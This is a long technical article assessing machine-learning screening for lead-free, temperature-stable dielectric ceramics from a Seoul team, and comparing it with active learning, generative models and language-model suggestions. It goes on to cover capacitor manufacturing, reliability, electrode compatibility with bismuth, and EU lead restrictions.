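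The university's graph of earlier lead-free ceramics marks all three materials with stars. The SNBT star matters as much as the other two because it helps show how much of any improvement comes from the tin. If the best earlier ceramic with a similar dielectric constant changed by 25% over the X7R range, SNBT by 16% and SNBTS1 by 13%, SNBTS1 would beat the earlier ceramic by 12 percentage points, but 9 of those would come from SNBT and only 3 from the tin. Those 3 points could still be valuable, because they would bring the ceramic within the 15% limit.

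Whether the model deserves credit for the larger share of the improvement depends on where SNBT came from. If the model picked SNBT out of the 150 million compositions, it gets credit for the whole improvement. If the team already knew SNBT was a good ceramic, the model contributed the suggestion to add tin and the right amount of it. The account calls SNBT a reference material, which better fits the team already knowing it but doesn't rule out the model having picked it.

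Pure barium titanate is a weak baseline for SNBT too, because capacitors based on modified barium titanate already meet the X8R standard, as *Thermodynamic stability of the tetragonal tungsten bronze “Sr2NaNb5O15”* notes.

### What two successes can prove

Two successes from random picks would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 22% of the candidates are good. If a share p of the candidates is good, two independent picks both succeed with probability p², which equals 5% when p is √0.05, or about 22%.

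SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 are too similar to be independent, which lowers the limit. If r is the correlation between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed becomes

p² + r · p · (1 − p)

Setting this equal to 5% gives a new lower limit for each value of r:

| Correlation between the two outcomes | Lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 1 (always the same) | 5% |

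At a correlation of 1, the second ceramic adds no information. Making more candidates would raise the limit quickly if they were different enough to count as independent tests. Five successes out of five would raise it to 55%, and ten out of ten to 74%.

Even a high success rate would not show that the model helped. An experienced ceramicist who knew SNBT might have tried 1 or 2% tin anyway, since tin is a common additive in titanates. To find out, the team could ask experts to choose compositions without seeing the model's predictions, then make and measure those too. If three ceramics chosen using the model all worked and three chosen by experts all failed, a split that clean would happen by chance 1 time in 20. Experts would probably do better than that, so a realistic test has to be larger. With ten ceramics on each side, ten successes against five would be fairly convincing, since that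 would happen by chance only about 1 time in 60. Nine against five would happen by chance about 1 time in 14.

Random compositions make a useful second control. They should be drawn from compositions that pass every filter except the model's prediction of the dielectric constant, because the full grid contains many impossible formulas that would be too easy to beat. If SNBT was the starting point, an even more demanding control would add 1 or 2% of various other elements to it at random, to test whether the model's selection of tin was better than a random choice.

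Each group should get the same effort in the laboratory. A team that tries five firing temperatures for the model's choices and one for the rest will unintentionally favour the model. The simplest safeguard is to give the samples code numbers, so that the people who fire and measure them don't know which group each belongs to.

Making a few ceramics that the model predicts will fail would also be useful. SNBT with 5 or 10% tin would be easy to add, since the laboratory already has the powders. If the model correctly predicted the tin content at which the benefit ends, that would be better evidence that it had learned something about tin than a third success at 1.5%.

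## One-pass screening compared with other ways of searching

The Seoul team trained its model once, screened about 150 million compositions and made two of them. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* does not mention retraining the model on the laboratory results. Many other teams use active learning, in which they make a few ceramics, add the measurements to the training data and use the updated model to choose the next few. Some teams use a generative model to produce new compositions instead of listing every possible mixture in advance, and others ask a language model for suggestions.

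### Training once

A single pass can work well. In *Accelerated design of AgNbO3-based ceramics with high energy storage performance* (2025), researchers used machine learning to choose a silver niobate ceramic containing samarium and tantalum. They predicted that its recoverable energy density, the energy it releases per unit volume when the capacitor discharges, would be 6.76 ± 0.55 J/cm³, and they measured 7.0 J/cm³. The error was less than half the stated uncertainty, and the prediction was too low, whereas the winner's curse would have made it too high. But this was the study's best ceramic, so the match doesn't show how accurate the other predictions were.

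The tungsten bronze ceramic that Osama describes came from much less data than the Seoul team had. Its developers started with 250 samples with known dielectric constants and 162 with known temperature coefficients (the change per degree). They cut 24 descriptors to six. The models helped them choose the tungsten bronze family and then the bismuth and germanium substitutions. The ceramic has a dielectric constant of 185 and a tan δ of 0.0005. Its capacitance changes by at most 30 parts per million per degree, or 0.3% over 100 degrees, while X7R allows 15%. The developers then made prototype chip capacitors from the ceramic.

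The researchers tested their models on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Repeating the split shows how much the score depends on which samples are in the test set, but it does not prevent leakage if the data include series of samples from the same papers.

### Feeding each result back

A team using active learning has to decide what it wants from each new sample. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* describes the main aim as improving the model, for example by choosing samples on which an ensemble disagrees. A ceramics team also wants a better ceramic, so it may use a score that rewards both high predictions and uncertain ones. One such score is the expected improvement:

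EI = σ · [φ(z) + z · Φ(z)], where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ is the predicted value, σ is its uncertainty and "best" is the highest value measured so far. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The result is the average amount by which a sample would exceed "best", counting any shortfall as zero.

Suppose the record is 64 and the model offers two invented candidates:

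| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 66 ± 1 | 62 ± 8 |
| Expected improvement | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Prediction minus uncertainty | 65 | 54 |

B will probably fall short of the record, but its expected improvement is higher than A's because it could also beat the record by a wide margin. A cautious ranking, which subtracts the uncertainty from each prediction, puts A far ahead. That ranking suits a team that will make only two ceramics, while a team planning more rounds can take the risk on B because even a failure would help it choose what to make next.

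In *Accelerated Search for BaTiO3-Based Ceramics with Large Energy Storage at Low Fields*, Yuan, Tian and colleagues (2019) used expected improvement to search about 9 million variants of barium titanate. They allowed calcium and strontium on the A site and zirconium, tin and hafnium on the B site, in steps of 1%. Their training data came from 182 ceramics made in one laboratory, which avoids the differences between furnaces that affect data collected from many papers. To estimate uncertainty, they trained 1,000 models on random resamples of the data.

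They made four ceramics per round for eight rounds. The best of the 32, made in the sixth round, stored 69.5 millijoules per cubic centimetre (mJ/cm³), about 8% more than the best of the original 182. The best result per round fell at first, so a team that stopped after a few poor rounds would have missed this ceramic. It fell again after the sixth round.

Yuan and colleagues then used physics to narrow the search. They expected the best ceramics to lie at the crossover between ordinary ferroelectrics and relaxors, where a material polarizes strongly in a field but loses most of its polarization when the field is removed. They trained a classifier to recognise compositions at this crossover and searched only those. After two rounds they found a ceramic that stored about 73 mJ/cm³ and returned about 90% of the energy put into it. The drop from six rounds to two is more striking than the 5%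 gain over the earlier 69.5 mJ/cm³, which could be luck because each search ran only once.

Several of the same researchers also worked with Wang and colleagues on ceramics that change temperature under a voltage. The team compared two models for active learning. The first was trained only on 1,421 direct measurements of the temperature change, and the second was also trained on 4,721 indirect ones. In a representative test on unseen materials, the first reached an R² of 0.66 and the second 0.90.

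Within three rounds, the second model led the team to a ceramic with a strong response at low temperatures and a working range of 75 degrees. The first model kept overestimating its candidates and found nothing much better than the ceramics it had started with. Feedback therefore does not quickly correct a model that is wrong across most of the search space, because each round adds only a few samples.

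Wang and colleagues stopped after three rounds, partly because making and measuring each ceramic took so long. If a round takes two weeks, eight rounds take about four months. A laboratory with enough furnace space could make 32 ceramics from a single shortlist in a few weeks. Larger batches shorten active learning too, but researchers cannot use the results from one sample to choose others in the same batch.

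Active learning also produces data on failed experiments, which published papers tend to leave out. In *Experimental search for high-temperature ferroelectric perovskites guided by two-step machine learning*, the researchers fed their laboratory results back into the search, so any sample that separated into several compounds was a useful example of what does not form a perovskite.

### Generating compositions

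A generative model learns from known compositions and produces new ones that resemble them. In one common design, a neural network called an encoder compresses each composition into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, turns those numbers back into a composition. Once the networks are trained, researchers can pick new sets of numbers close to those of good materials and decode them into new compositions.

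Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Generative learning facilitated discovery of high-entropy ceramic dielectrics for capacitive energy storage*, used this design to search for thin films that store a lot of energy. They started with bismuth magnesium titanate and made 77 films by trial and error, the best of which stored 87 J/cm³. They wanted high-entropy films, which mix many elements on the same sites. The entropy is

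S = −R · Σ xi · ln xi

where R is the gas constant, xi is the share of a site that element i occupies, and the sum covers both the A and B sites. Pure barium titanate scores 0, and a high-entropy material needs at least 1.5R.

About 100 billion mixtures were possible. The team's generative model produced 2,144 candidates that a classifier predicted would store more than 65 J/cm³. Another model ranked them, and the team made the top five, trying several annealing temperatures for each. The best film stored 156 J/cm³. Its formula, Bi0.87La0.08Sr0.05Ti0.41Mg0.39Mn0.15Zr0.05O3, gives an entropy of 1.64R.

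Three of the five films contained pyrochlore, an unwanted crystal structure, so a composition that resembles known perovskites may still not form a pure perovskite. The team counts only the five targeted experiments, but the model also needed the 77 earlier films as training data, making 82 films in total.

Li and colleagues also searched in one pass, since they chose all five films at once, but they used a generator instead of a grid. A computer that makes a million predictions per second could score all 100 billion compositions with one model in about 28 hours, so the generator was not strictly necessary for speed. Its main advantage is that it concentrates on compositions similar to good known ones, where predictions are more reliable, though this also makes it unlikely to produce anything very different.

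Two years later, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Active learning in latent spaces enables rapid inverse design of ferroelectric ceramics*, combined a generative model with active learning. Their search covered the arrangement of polar regions as well as the composition. Physicists usually simulate how these regions develop with the time-dependent Ginzburg–Landau equation,

∂P/∂t = −L · δF/δP

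where P is the polarization at each point, F the total energy and L a constant that sets the speed of the response. The polarization keeps changing in whatever direction lowers the energy. Solving this step by step for every composition takes too much computing, so Xi and colleagues used the generative model to sample the resulting patterns.

Four rounds of synthesis produced relaxors based on sodium bismuth titanate that stored about 2.3 J/cm³ at 200 kilovolts per centimetre (kV/cm). Their efficiency was about 80%, so each cycle turned roughly 0.6 J/cm³ into heat.

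### Asking a language model

Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they can suggest compositions without a separate dataset. A team at Penn State tried this for lead-free piezoelectrics based on potassium sodium niobate. The team wanted to raise d33, the charge a material produces per unit of force, measured in picocoulombs per newton (pC/N).

In *Design and Realization of High Performance Textured Lead-Free Piezoelectric Ceramics*, Nanda, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave a language model ten known compositions with their d33 values and a template for new formulas. They used seven instructions, such as adding new elements or changing the ratio of potassium to sodium. The five most promising suggestions had predicted d33 values of 660 to 685 pC/N.

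The researchers rejected four of the five. In three, the amounts of the main components added up to 1.005 instead of 1, although they had warned against wrong sums in the prompt. The fourth contained more bismuth than the researchers considered good for its electrical properties. Software could have rejected the same four with a simple charge check, since all contain too much bismuth for their charges to balance. In the fourth, the bismuth compound has 6.1 positive charges for every six negative ones.

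Dehnel and Lucas (2026) report in *AI streamlines search for new ceramics that generate electricity* that the remaining ceramic had a d33 of about 440 pC/N. The abstract of *Design and Realization of High Performance Textured Lead-Free Piezoelectric Ceramics* gives a range of 440 to 500. The prediction of 660 was therefore 32 to 50% too high. Even so, the ceramic produces about three times as much charge as conventional materials of its kind. The researchers then used their own expertise to align the grains, which raised the d33 to about 620.

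Active learning is another way to search this family of materials. In *Multi-iteration active learning for the composition design of potassium–sodium niobate ceramics*, Hu, Huang and colleagues used repeated rounds of it to raise the piezoelectric coefficient.

Nanda and colleagues also tested how well the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 predicts d33. They gave it nine of the ten known compositions and asked for the value of the tenth. The average error over all ten was 67.7 pC/N. They then asked about the ceramic they had chosen and a second one that had performed worse in the laboratory. The model ranked the two in the wrong order, predicting 532 for the better ceramic and 582 for the worse one.

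Feedback did not help much. When the researchers gave the model a value of 660 for the better ceramic, it raised its prediction for the worse one by 50. When they gave it a value of only 450 for the worse one, it lowered its prediction for the better one by 49. Both times it moved its estimate towards the new number without accounting for a likely reason for the difference, an iron oxide additive found only in the better ceramic. The test is also flawed, because the "true" value of 660 is the original prediction and well above what the team measured.

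Other researchers check a language model's suggestions by calculation before anyone makes the materials. Hridoy, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning*, collected 120 suggestions for crystals with very high dielectric constants. For the first 60, they gave the model general rules, and none of the crystals met the target. For the other 60, they gave it small groups of related materials and more detailed physics, and five (8.3%) met the target. Swapping similar elements in known crystals had a 3.3% success rate, even by an easier standard. Because the 8.3% comes from only 60 suggestions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 18%.

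The second set of 60 suggestions cost only $15, about $0.25 each, not counting the calculations. The best candidate was Ba2TiHfO6, with a calculated dielectric constant of 637. It counted as new because it was not in the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals. But it is barium titanate with half the titanium replaced by hafnium, and Yuan and colleagues had already made hafnium-doped barium titanates in 2019. In a fired ceramic, the titanium and hafnium would probably mix at random, so the ceramic's dielectric constant could be quite different from the one calculated for an ordered crystal.

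### Why the results cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the results and declare a winner, but the energy a dielectric stores depends heavily on the applied field. If the dielectric constant does not change with the field, the energy density is

U = ½ · ε0 · εr · E²

where E is the field. Rearranging this gives the constant εr that an ideal material would need to store the same energy at the same field:

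| Study | Sample | Energy density (J/cm³) | Field (kV/cm) | Equivalent dielectric constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Bulk ceramic | 0.073 | 20 | 4,100 |
| Xi and colleagues | Ceramic | 2.3 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Li and colleagues | Film about 160 nm thick | 156 | 5,104 | 135 |

The film's energy density is about 2,000 times that of the barium titanate ceramic, but its equivalent dielectric constant is the lowest in the comparison. Very thin films can survive much stronger fields than bulk ceramics. Reaching 5,104 kV/cm takes about 82 volts across the film but would take half a million volts across a disc 1 mm thick. The film also contains so little material that one square centimetre of it stores about 2.5 millijoules, while the same area of a 1 mm barium titanate disc stores about 7 millijoules at its much weaker field.

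Later studies report far higher energy densities than the 2019 search. *From trial-and-error to intelligent design*, from Tsinghua University Press, reports 10.8 J/cm³ for a high-entropy ceramic based on barium titanate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reached 17.2 J/cm³ in *Designing Pb-Free High-Entropy Relaxor Ferroelectrics with Machine Learning Assistance*. But the 2019 team deliberately limited the electric field to 20 kV/cm, so these numbers do not measure how much the search methods have improved.

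The same problem affects comparisons within one laboratory. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team achieves progress in multiphase polarization regulation* (2026) describes both the 2.3 J/cm³ ceramics and an earlier ceramic that was designed with physics simulations and stores 6.8 J/cm³. If the dielectric constant stayed the same, raising the field from 200 to 344 kV/cm would by itself increase the energy density from 2.3 to 6.8 J/cm³.

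The teams also had different goals. The Seoul ceramics and the tungsten bronze are meant to have a steady dielectric constant. Stored energy depends on how much polarization a field adds and how much of it disappears when the field is removed, so a material can store energy well at room temperature even if its dielectric constant changes too much when heated. The best barium titanates of Yuan and colleagues may well fail X7R because they lie close to a ferroelectric transition. The tungsten bronze is extremely steady, but it stores only about one-eighteenth as much charge per volt as a material with a constant of 3,400. Penn State's results, in pC/N, can't sensibly be converted into either measure.

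Comparisons within a single study, such as between Yuan and colleagues' two searches or Wang and colleagues' two models, are more reliable. To compare one-pass screening with active learning fairly, a laboratory would have to run both with the same starting data, target and number of new samples.

### What a single pass saves and what it risks

One-pass screening requires little new lab work because other laboratories have already done most of the experiments. The Seoul team could use 1,202 published records and make only two ceramics, while Yuan and colleagues made 32 in their first search. A team can also fire all its samples together, and it can screen the same grid again for a different temperature range without making anything new. A laboratory that can make only two or three samples would gain little from repeated rounds.

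In one-pass screening, nothing corrects the model when it is wrong. Suppose a model overestimates every composition rich in strontium by 500. Those compositions will take up much of the shortlist, and a team that makes ten of them at once may find that all ten fail for the same reason. If the team makes five first and retrains the model on the results, it may spot the error and choose the other five differently. Splitting the batch takes a few more weeks but requires no extra samples.

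A team that has finished a single pass can still add feedback later. Simply adding two new records to 1,202 old ones would barely change most models, but the correction that Wang and colleagues use for indirect measurements could give a laboratory's own results more influence. Adapted to this case, it would be

ylab = ρ · yliterature + d

where yliterature is the prediction from published data, ρ is a scaling factor and d is a correction that varies with composition. The Seoul team could begin to estimate d from SNBT and its two tin-containing versions. Since the three are so similar, the estimate would be useful only for compositions close to them, and the team would have to make some quite different ceramics to correct the rest of the grid.

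## From a test ceramic to a working capacitor, and what it means for lead

To make a commercial capacitor from SNBTS1 or SNBTS2, a manufacturer would have to stack hundreds of layers of the ceramic, each about a micrometre thick, in a chip that works for years under voltage and heat. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* reports two of the properties that matter, dielectric constant and loss, over a range of temperatures. It doesn't mention thin layers or tests of breakdown, leakage current, lifetime or behaviour in strong electric fields.

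### Making the layers

Capacitor makers mix the ceramic powder with a solvent and a binder, spread the slurry on a plastic film and dry it into a flexible "green sheet". They print electrodes on the sheets in metal paste, stack and press the sheets, cut the stack into chips, and fire the ceramic and metal together. Customers keep asking for smaller chips that hold more charge, as Murata's *Next Generation Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* describes, and making the layers thinner is the easiest way to provide them.

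Thin layers need very clean powder. A pore one micrometre wide does no harm in a disc 1 mm thick, but it can short-circuit a layer one micrometre thick. Because the layers are connected in parallel, one flaw can ruin the whole chip. A chip with 500 layers of 1 mm² contains 5 cm² of ceramic. If there is one serious flaw per 100 cm², about 5% of the chips will contain at least one.

Much capacitor research therefore deals with powder and slurry. In *Exploration of surface treatment and liquid additive processing for enhanced multilayer ceramic capacitors*, Cheon, Nam and colleagues coated fine barium titanate powder with silanes (silicon compounds) so that it would spread more evenly in the slurry, then compared the resulting sheets and sample chips. In *Enhancement of dielectric properties and microstructure control of BaTiO3*, Choi, Lee and colleagues made barium titanate by reacting solids,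 because they considered powder grown in hot, pressurized water too defective for car capacitors.

The grains must be small too. Boundaries between grains impede leakage current, so manufacturers want several grains between one electrode and the next. A 1 µm layer has room for only two or three grains of 0.4 µm. The university's account does not give the grain size of the Seoul ceramics. If the grains are several micrometres across, the team will have to make them smaller, which may change the dielectric constant and how it varies with temperature.

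### Keeping the capacitance under voltage

A strong steady field lowers the dielectric constant of a ferroelectric or relaxor because the ions have already moved most of the way, so a small extra voltage moves them less. A common approximation for titanates is

εr(E) = εr(0) / [1 + 3β · (ε0 · εr(0))³ · E²]^(1/3)

where εr(0) is the dielectric constant in a weak field, E is the steady field and β measures how quickly the crystal stiffens. No one has published β for the Seoul ceramics. With 8 × 10⁹ V·m⁵/C³, a plausible value for barium strontium titanate, the formula gives these results for a layer 1 µm thick:

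| Steady voltage | Ceramic that starts at 3,422 | Ceramic that starts at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 3,422 | 2,000 |
| 1 V | 2,886 | 1,918 |
| 5 V | 1,313 | 1,227 |

With no voltage applied, the first ceramic stores 71% more charge per volt than the second. At 5 volts, it stores only 7% more. The gap shrinks because εr(0) almost cancels out of the formula in strong fields, so the result depends mainly on β. A ceramic with a modest dielectric constant and a low β can therefore make a better capacitor than one with a high constant.

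The X7R code does not cover this effect, so a chip can keep its rating and still lose more than half its capacitance in use. Researchers who study sodium bismuth titanate for energy storage already pay attention to field strength. *Multiscale synergistic design for enhanced energy storage performance* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the material's performance in a range of electric fields.

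Some of the equipment that needs heat-stable capacitors runs at hundreds of volts, which calls for much thicker layers. If a ceramic can safely withstand 10 volts per micrometre, a capacitor for an 800-volt electric car needs layers of 80 µm. Capacitance per unit volume, ignoring the electrodes, is

C / volume = ε0 · εr / d²

so going from 1 µm to 80 µm divides it by 6,400. A ceramic that can withstand twice the field allows layers half as thick and quadruples the capacitance in the same volume. For high-voltage parts, then, breakdown strength can matter more than the dielectric constant.

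### Leakage and lifetime

No insulator is perfect, and a charged capacitor slowly discharges through its own ceramic. The time this takes is roughly

τ = ρ · ε0 · εr

where ρ is the resistivity. The area and thickness of the layers cancel out, so researchers can estimate τ from a disc. Manufacturers often require 1,000 seconds at 25 °C and 100 seconds at 125 °C, with looser limits for chips of very high capacitance. At a dielectric constant of 3,422, 100 seconds requires a resistivity of about 3.3 × 10⁹ ohm-metres. The Seoul team's loss curves may show signs of leakage at high temperatures, but a loss measured with alternating voltage does not give the resistivity under a steady one.

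Resistance also falls with age. Firing leaves some oxygen sites in the crystal empty, and each vacancy acts like a positive charge. Under a steady voltage, the vacancies drift towards the negative electrode and pile up there until the ceramic starts to conduct. This matters for sodium bismuth titanate because a slight shortage of bismuth makes its oxygen much more mobile.

Nobody wants to wait twenty years for a result, so manufacturers test chips at a higher voltage and temperature than they will meet in use. They usually convert the test time to a lifetime in service with

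t_use / t_test = (V_test / V_use)ⁿ · exp[(Ea / k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, n describes how strongly voltage speeds up ageing, and Ea is the energy barrier that the ageing process has to overcome. For barium titanate chips, n is often near 3 and Ea near 1.1 electronvolts. With these values, 1,000 hours at 125 °C and twice the working voltage correspond to about 33 years at 85 °C. If Ea is only 0.8 electronvolts, the same test corresponds to about 12 years.

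For a new ceramic both constants are unknown, so its developers have to find them by testing at several voltages and temperatures. They also need many chips, because the earliest failures matter most to a carmaker. Some failures have little to do with the dielectric's composition. One familiar cause is a circuit board that bends and cracks the chip soldered to it. *Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, by Laadjal and Cardoso, reviews how these chips fail.

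### Nickel electrodes and bismuth

Most multilayer capacitors have nickel electrodes because nickel is cheap. If the capacitors were fired in air, the nickel would turn into nickel oxide, which conducts poorly. Manufacturers therefore fire them in nitrogen with a little hydrogen and water vapour, which keeps the oxygen level extremely low.

So little oxygen can damage a ceramic that contains bismuth. If the oxygen level is low enough, bismuth oxide gives up its oxygen:

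2 Bi2O3 → 4 Bi + 3 O2

According to standard thermodynamic data, bismuth oxide turns to metal at 1,100 °C when the oxygen pressure falls below very roughly 10⁻⁵ atmospheres. Nickel stays metallic only below about 10⁻⁹ atmospheres, so no oxygen level keeps the bismuth as an oxide and the nickel as a metal. Bismuth metal melts at 271 °C, so it would be liquid in the furnace and could alloy with the nickel or leave conducting paths through the ceramic.

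A perovskite binds its bismuth more tightly than pure bismuth oxide does, which lowers the threshold. But the threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 10,000 to make the ceramic compatible with nickel at this temperature.

The Seoul ceramics very probably face this problem, because their names suggest they are based on sodium bismuth titanate. If the assumed formula with 30% strontium is right, bismuth fills 35% of the A sites, which is far too much to treat as a trace additive.

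Researchers who build multilayer capacitors from bismuth-rich ceramics commonly avoid the problem by replacing nickel with platinum or a mixture of silver and palladium, which they can fire in air. Before nickel took over in the 1990s, some capacitor manufacturers also used silver–palladium electrodes, and added bismuth compounds to barium titanate so that it would sinter at a temperature low enough not to melt them. A mixture with 70% silver starts to melt at around 1,150 °C. More silver makes the electrode cheaper but lowers its melting point, and too much palladium can react with the bismuth.

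Cost is the drawback. If the electrodes in the 500-layer chip are also 1 µm thick, they contain 0.5 mm³ of metal, or about 5.5 milligrams of the silver–palladium mixture, of which 1.6 milligrams is palladium. At an assumed price of $40 per gram, the palladium alone costs about 6.5 cents. The same volume of nickel costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Six cents may be more than the full price of a phone capacitor, but it matters little for a specialised part that sells for several dollars.

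Copper is a possible compromise. At 900 °C it stays metallic below very roughly 10⁻⁸ atmospheres of oxygen, close to the level at which pure bismuth oxide breaks down. A perovskite that binds bismuth a little more tightly than the pure oxide does might therefore survive firing with copper. The ceramic would have to sinter well below copper's melting point of 1,085 °C, which usually requires an additive that melts early and helps the grains join. Such additives tend to have low dielectric constants, so they can offset part of the improvement from the tin.

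A ceramic that contains bismuth can still be made into a capacitor. The tungsten bronze that Osama describes also contains bismuth, and its developers made prototype chips from it. It is harder to make such chips as cheaply as chips with nickel electrodes.

### The barium titanate that companies actually sell

Commercial X7R chips use doped barium titanate, typically with a dielectric constant of about 2,000 to 4,000. In X8R chips, which work up to 150 °C instead of 125 °C, the constant is often about 1,500 to 2,500. If the figure of 3,422 is right, the new ceramic's constant is well within the X7R range.

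The additives flatten barium titanate's curve and also make it suitable for nickel. Firing with little oxygen pulls some oxygen out of the crystal, and each missing atom leaves a vacancy and two electrons that could carry current. Manganese and magnesium counteract this by trapping electrons or making up for the missing charge. Rare earths such as dysprosium slow the drift of the vacancies, and Cheon and colleagues note that manufacturers usually add dysprosium as a powder to make chips more reliable. After sintering, manufacturers reheat the chips with slightly more oxygen to refill some of the vacancies.

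Manufacturers take the same care with their most stable capacitors, which have much lower dielectric constants. In *Electrical Properties of (Ba0.27CaSr)(Zr0.95Ti0.05)O3 Dielectric Ceramic*, Lee and Yoon tested a ceramic for Samwha Capacitor. They say it has "internal reducibility", which seems to be a mistranslation of the Korean for resistance to reduction. The ceramic contains barium, calcium, strontium, zirconium and titanium, all of which bind oxygen much more strongly than bismuth does.

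Jang, who led the Seoul team, knows this industrial work well. He co-wrote *Perspectives and challenges in multilayer ceramic capacitors for next generation electronics* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a review that covers ways to improve barium titanate layers through doping, chemical changes and control of the grains. Capacitor engineers would want to see a commercial X7R material on the university's graph, next to the pure barium titanate.

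A high dielectric constant at one temperature is not very impressive by itself. In *(1-x)BaTiO3-x(Na0.5K0.5)NbO3 ceramics for multilayer ceramic capacitors*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues reached 7,402, more than twice the reported Seoul value, with a loss below 1%. They added sodium potassium niobate, which lowers the Curie temperature of barium titanate and turns it into a relaxor once the niobate share exceeds 4%. Part of the gain probably comes from moving the peak in dielectric constant closer to room temperature, which would make it harder to keep the constant steady up to 125 °C.

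A small advantage at the same temperature rating wouldn't be worth much either. If a rival X7R ceramic has a dielectric constant of 3,000, the Seoul material stores 14% more charge in layers of the same thickness. The rival's manufacturer could match that by making its layers 6% thinner, because capacitance per unit volume is inversely proportional to the square of their thickness. That would be far easier than switching to a new ceramic and new electrodes.

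The case for the Seoul ceramics would be stronger if they worked above 125 °C, where barium titanate becomes harder to stabilise as the temperature rises. *Strain-engineered H(Ca1-xSrx)2Nb3O10 layered perovskite ceramics* describes barium titanate capacitors as unstable above 120 °C and tests layered niobates as a replacement. That description is too sweeping, since X8R chips made from barium titanate stay within 15% of their room-temperature capacitance up to 150 °C. Still, few commercial materials keep a dielectric constant above 3,000 at 150 or 175 °C. There is no evidence yet that either Seoul ceramic can, because the highest rating in the machine-written summary is X7R, which only extends to 125 °C.

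### Where electronics still uses lead

The Seoul ceramics are lead-free, but so is barium titanate. Most ceramic capacitors already have no lead in their dielectric, so replacing that dielectric with SNBTS1 would not remove any.

Lead remains in other electronic parts. The main piezoelectric ceramic, lead zirconate titanate, is about 64% lead by weight. Some capacitors for high voltages or high temperatures contain related lead compounds. Manufacturers also use lead in glass for resistors and seals, and in solders that have to stay solid during later soldering steps.

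The EU restricts all these uses under its RoHS directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment. The directive limits lead to 0.1% by weight in each homogeneous material, meaning any part with a uniform composition, such as the ceramic in a capacitor. Even a tiny piece of lead zirconate titanate in a large appliance is therefore banned unless an exemption covers it.

| Use | Position under RoHS | Could the Seoul ceramics replace it? |
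|---|---|---|
| Capacitors rated below 125 V AC or 250 V DC | General exemption ended in 2013 | Already lead-free |
| Capacitors rated at or above those voltages | Exempt | Possibly, if they withstand strong fields |
| Piezoelectric ceramics | Exempt | Unlikely without a strong piezoelectric response |
| Lead in glass for electronic parts | Exempt for specified uses | No |
| Solder with at least 85% lead | Exempt for specified uses | No |

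The exemptions are temporary. The European Commission revised them in September 2025 and set expiry dates in 2027 for most of these uses. Companies can apply for renewal, and if they apply on time, the exemption stays in force until the Commission decides. The Commission can renew an exemption if replacing the lead is technically impracticable, if the substitutes are unreliable, or if they would do more harm overall. To end one, it would therefore need evidence that manufacturers can make reliable parts from a lead-free ceramic, not just good laboratory results.

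Blizovsky names electric cars and power electronics as possible uses for the Seoul ceramics. Cars fall under a separate EU law on end-of-life vehicles, which has its own exemptions. Power converters are one of the few places where a new dielectric could replace lead. TDK's CeraLink capacitors, for example, use copper electrodes and a ceramic containing lead, lanthanum, zirconium and titanium. Their capacitance rises as the voltage approaches the working value, while most ferroelectric capacitors lose capacitance. To replace them, a Seoul ceramic would have to keep enough capacitance at several hundred volts, and the university has reported no measurements under those conditions.

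The relaxors that Xi and colleagues found by active learning also face competition from other lead-free materials. In *Multi-polar order engineering enables near ideal efficiency*, Fan, Qu and colleagues report a lead-free perovskite that stores 12 J/cm³ with an efficiency of about 95%, so it loses roughly 0.6 J/cm³ as heat in each cycle. Xi and colleagues' relaxors lose about the same amount but store only 2.3 J/cm³. Fan, Qu and colleagues also write that lead-based dielectrics dominate "high-performance capacitors", which can only be true of specialised parts, not of the chip capacitors in phones.

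Other groups have already made capacitors from lead-free ceramics, not just test discs. Wang, Song and colleagues made multilayer capacitors for power electronics that work over a broad range of temperatures (*Lead-Free High Permittivity Quasi-Linear Dielectrics for Giant Energy Storage Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, 2024). In a quasi-linear dielectric, polarization rises almost in proportion to the field, so the capacitance changes less with voltage. That property may matter more for replacing lead in power converters than a dielectric constant of 3,400 in a weak field.

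The Seoul ceramics are less promising as piezoelectrics. Most piezoelectric parts need a polarization that stays aligned after the manufacturer applies and removes a strong voltage, and relaxors designed for a flat dielectric curve tend to lose that alignment. Some relatives of sodium bismuth titanate change shape strongly while the voltage is on, which is useful in actuators, but the university reports no piezoelectric measurements of SNBT or its two tin-containing versions.

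### Links with industry

The university's account names multilayer capacitors as the main use for dielectrics like these, but mentions no company partner, prototype chip or production plan. The university does work with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a large capacitor maker. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Seoul National University Join Forces for Advanced Materials Research*, they signed an agreement on 22 September 2025 to run a joint research centre for five years. The centre covers materials, components and the use of AI in manufacturing, and one of its aims is to make Samsung's multilayer capacitors more competitive. Neither the university nor the newspaper connects the centre with the tin-containing ceramics.
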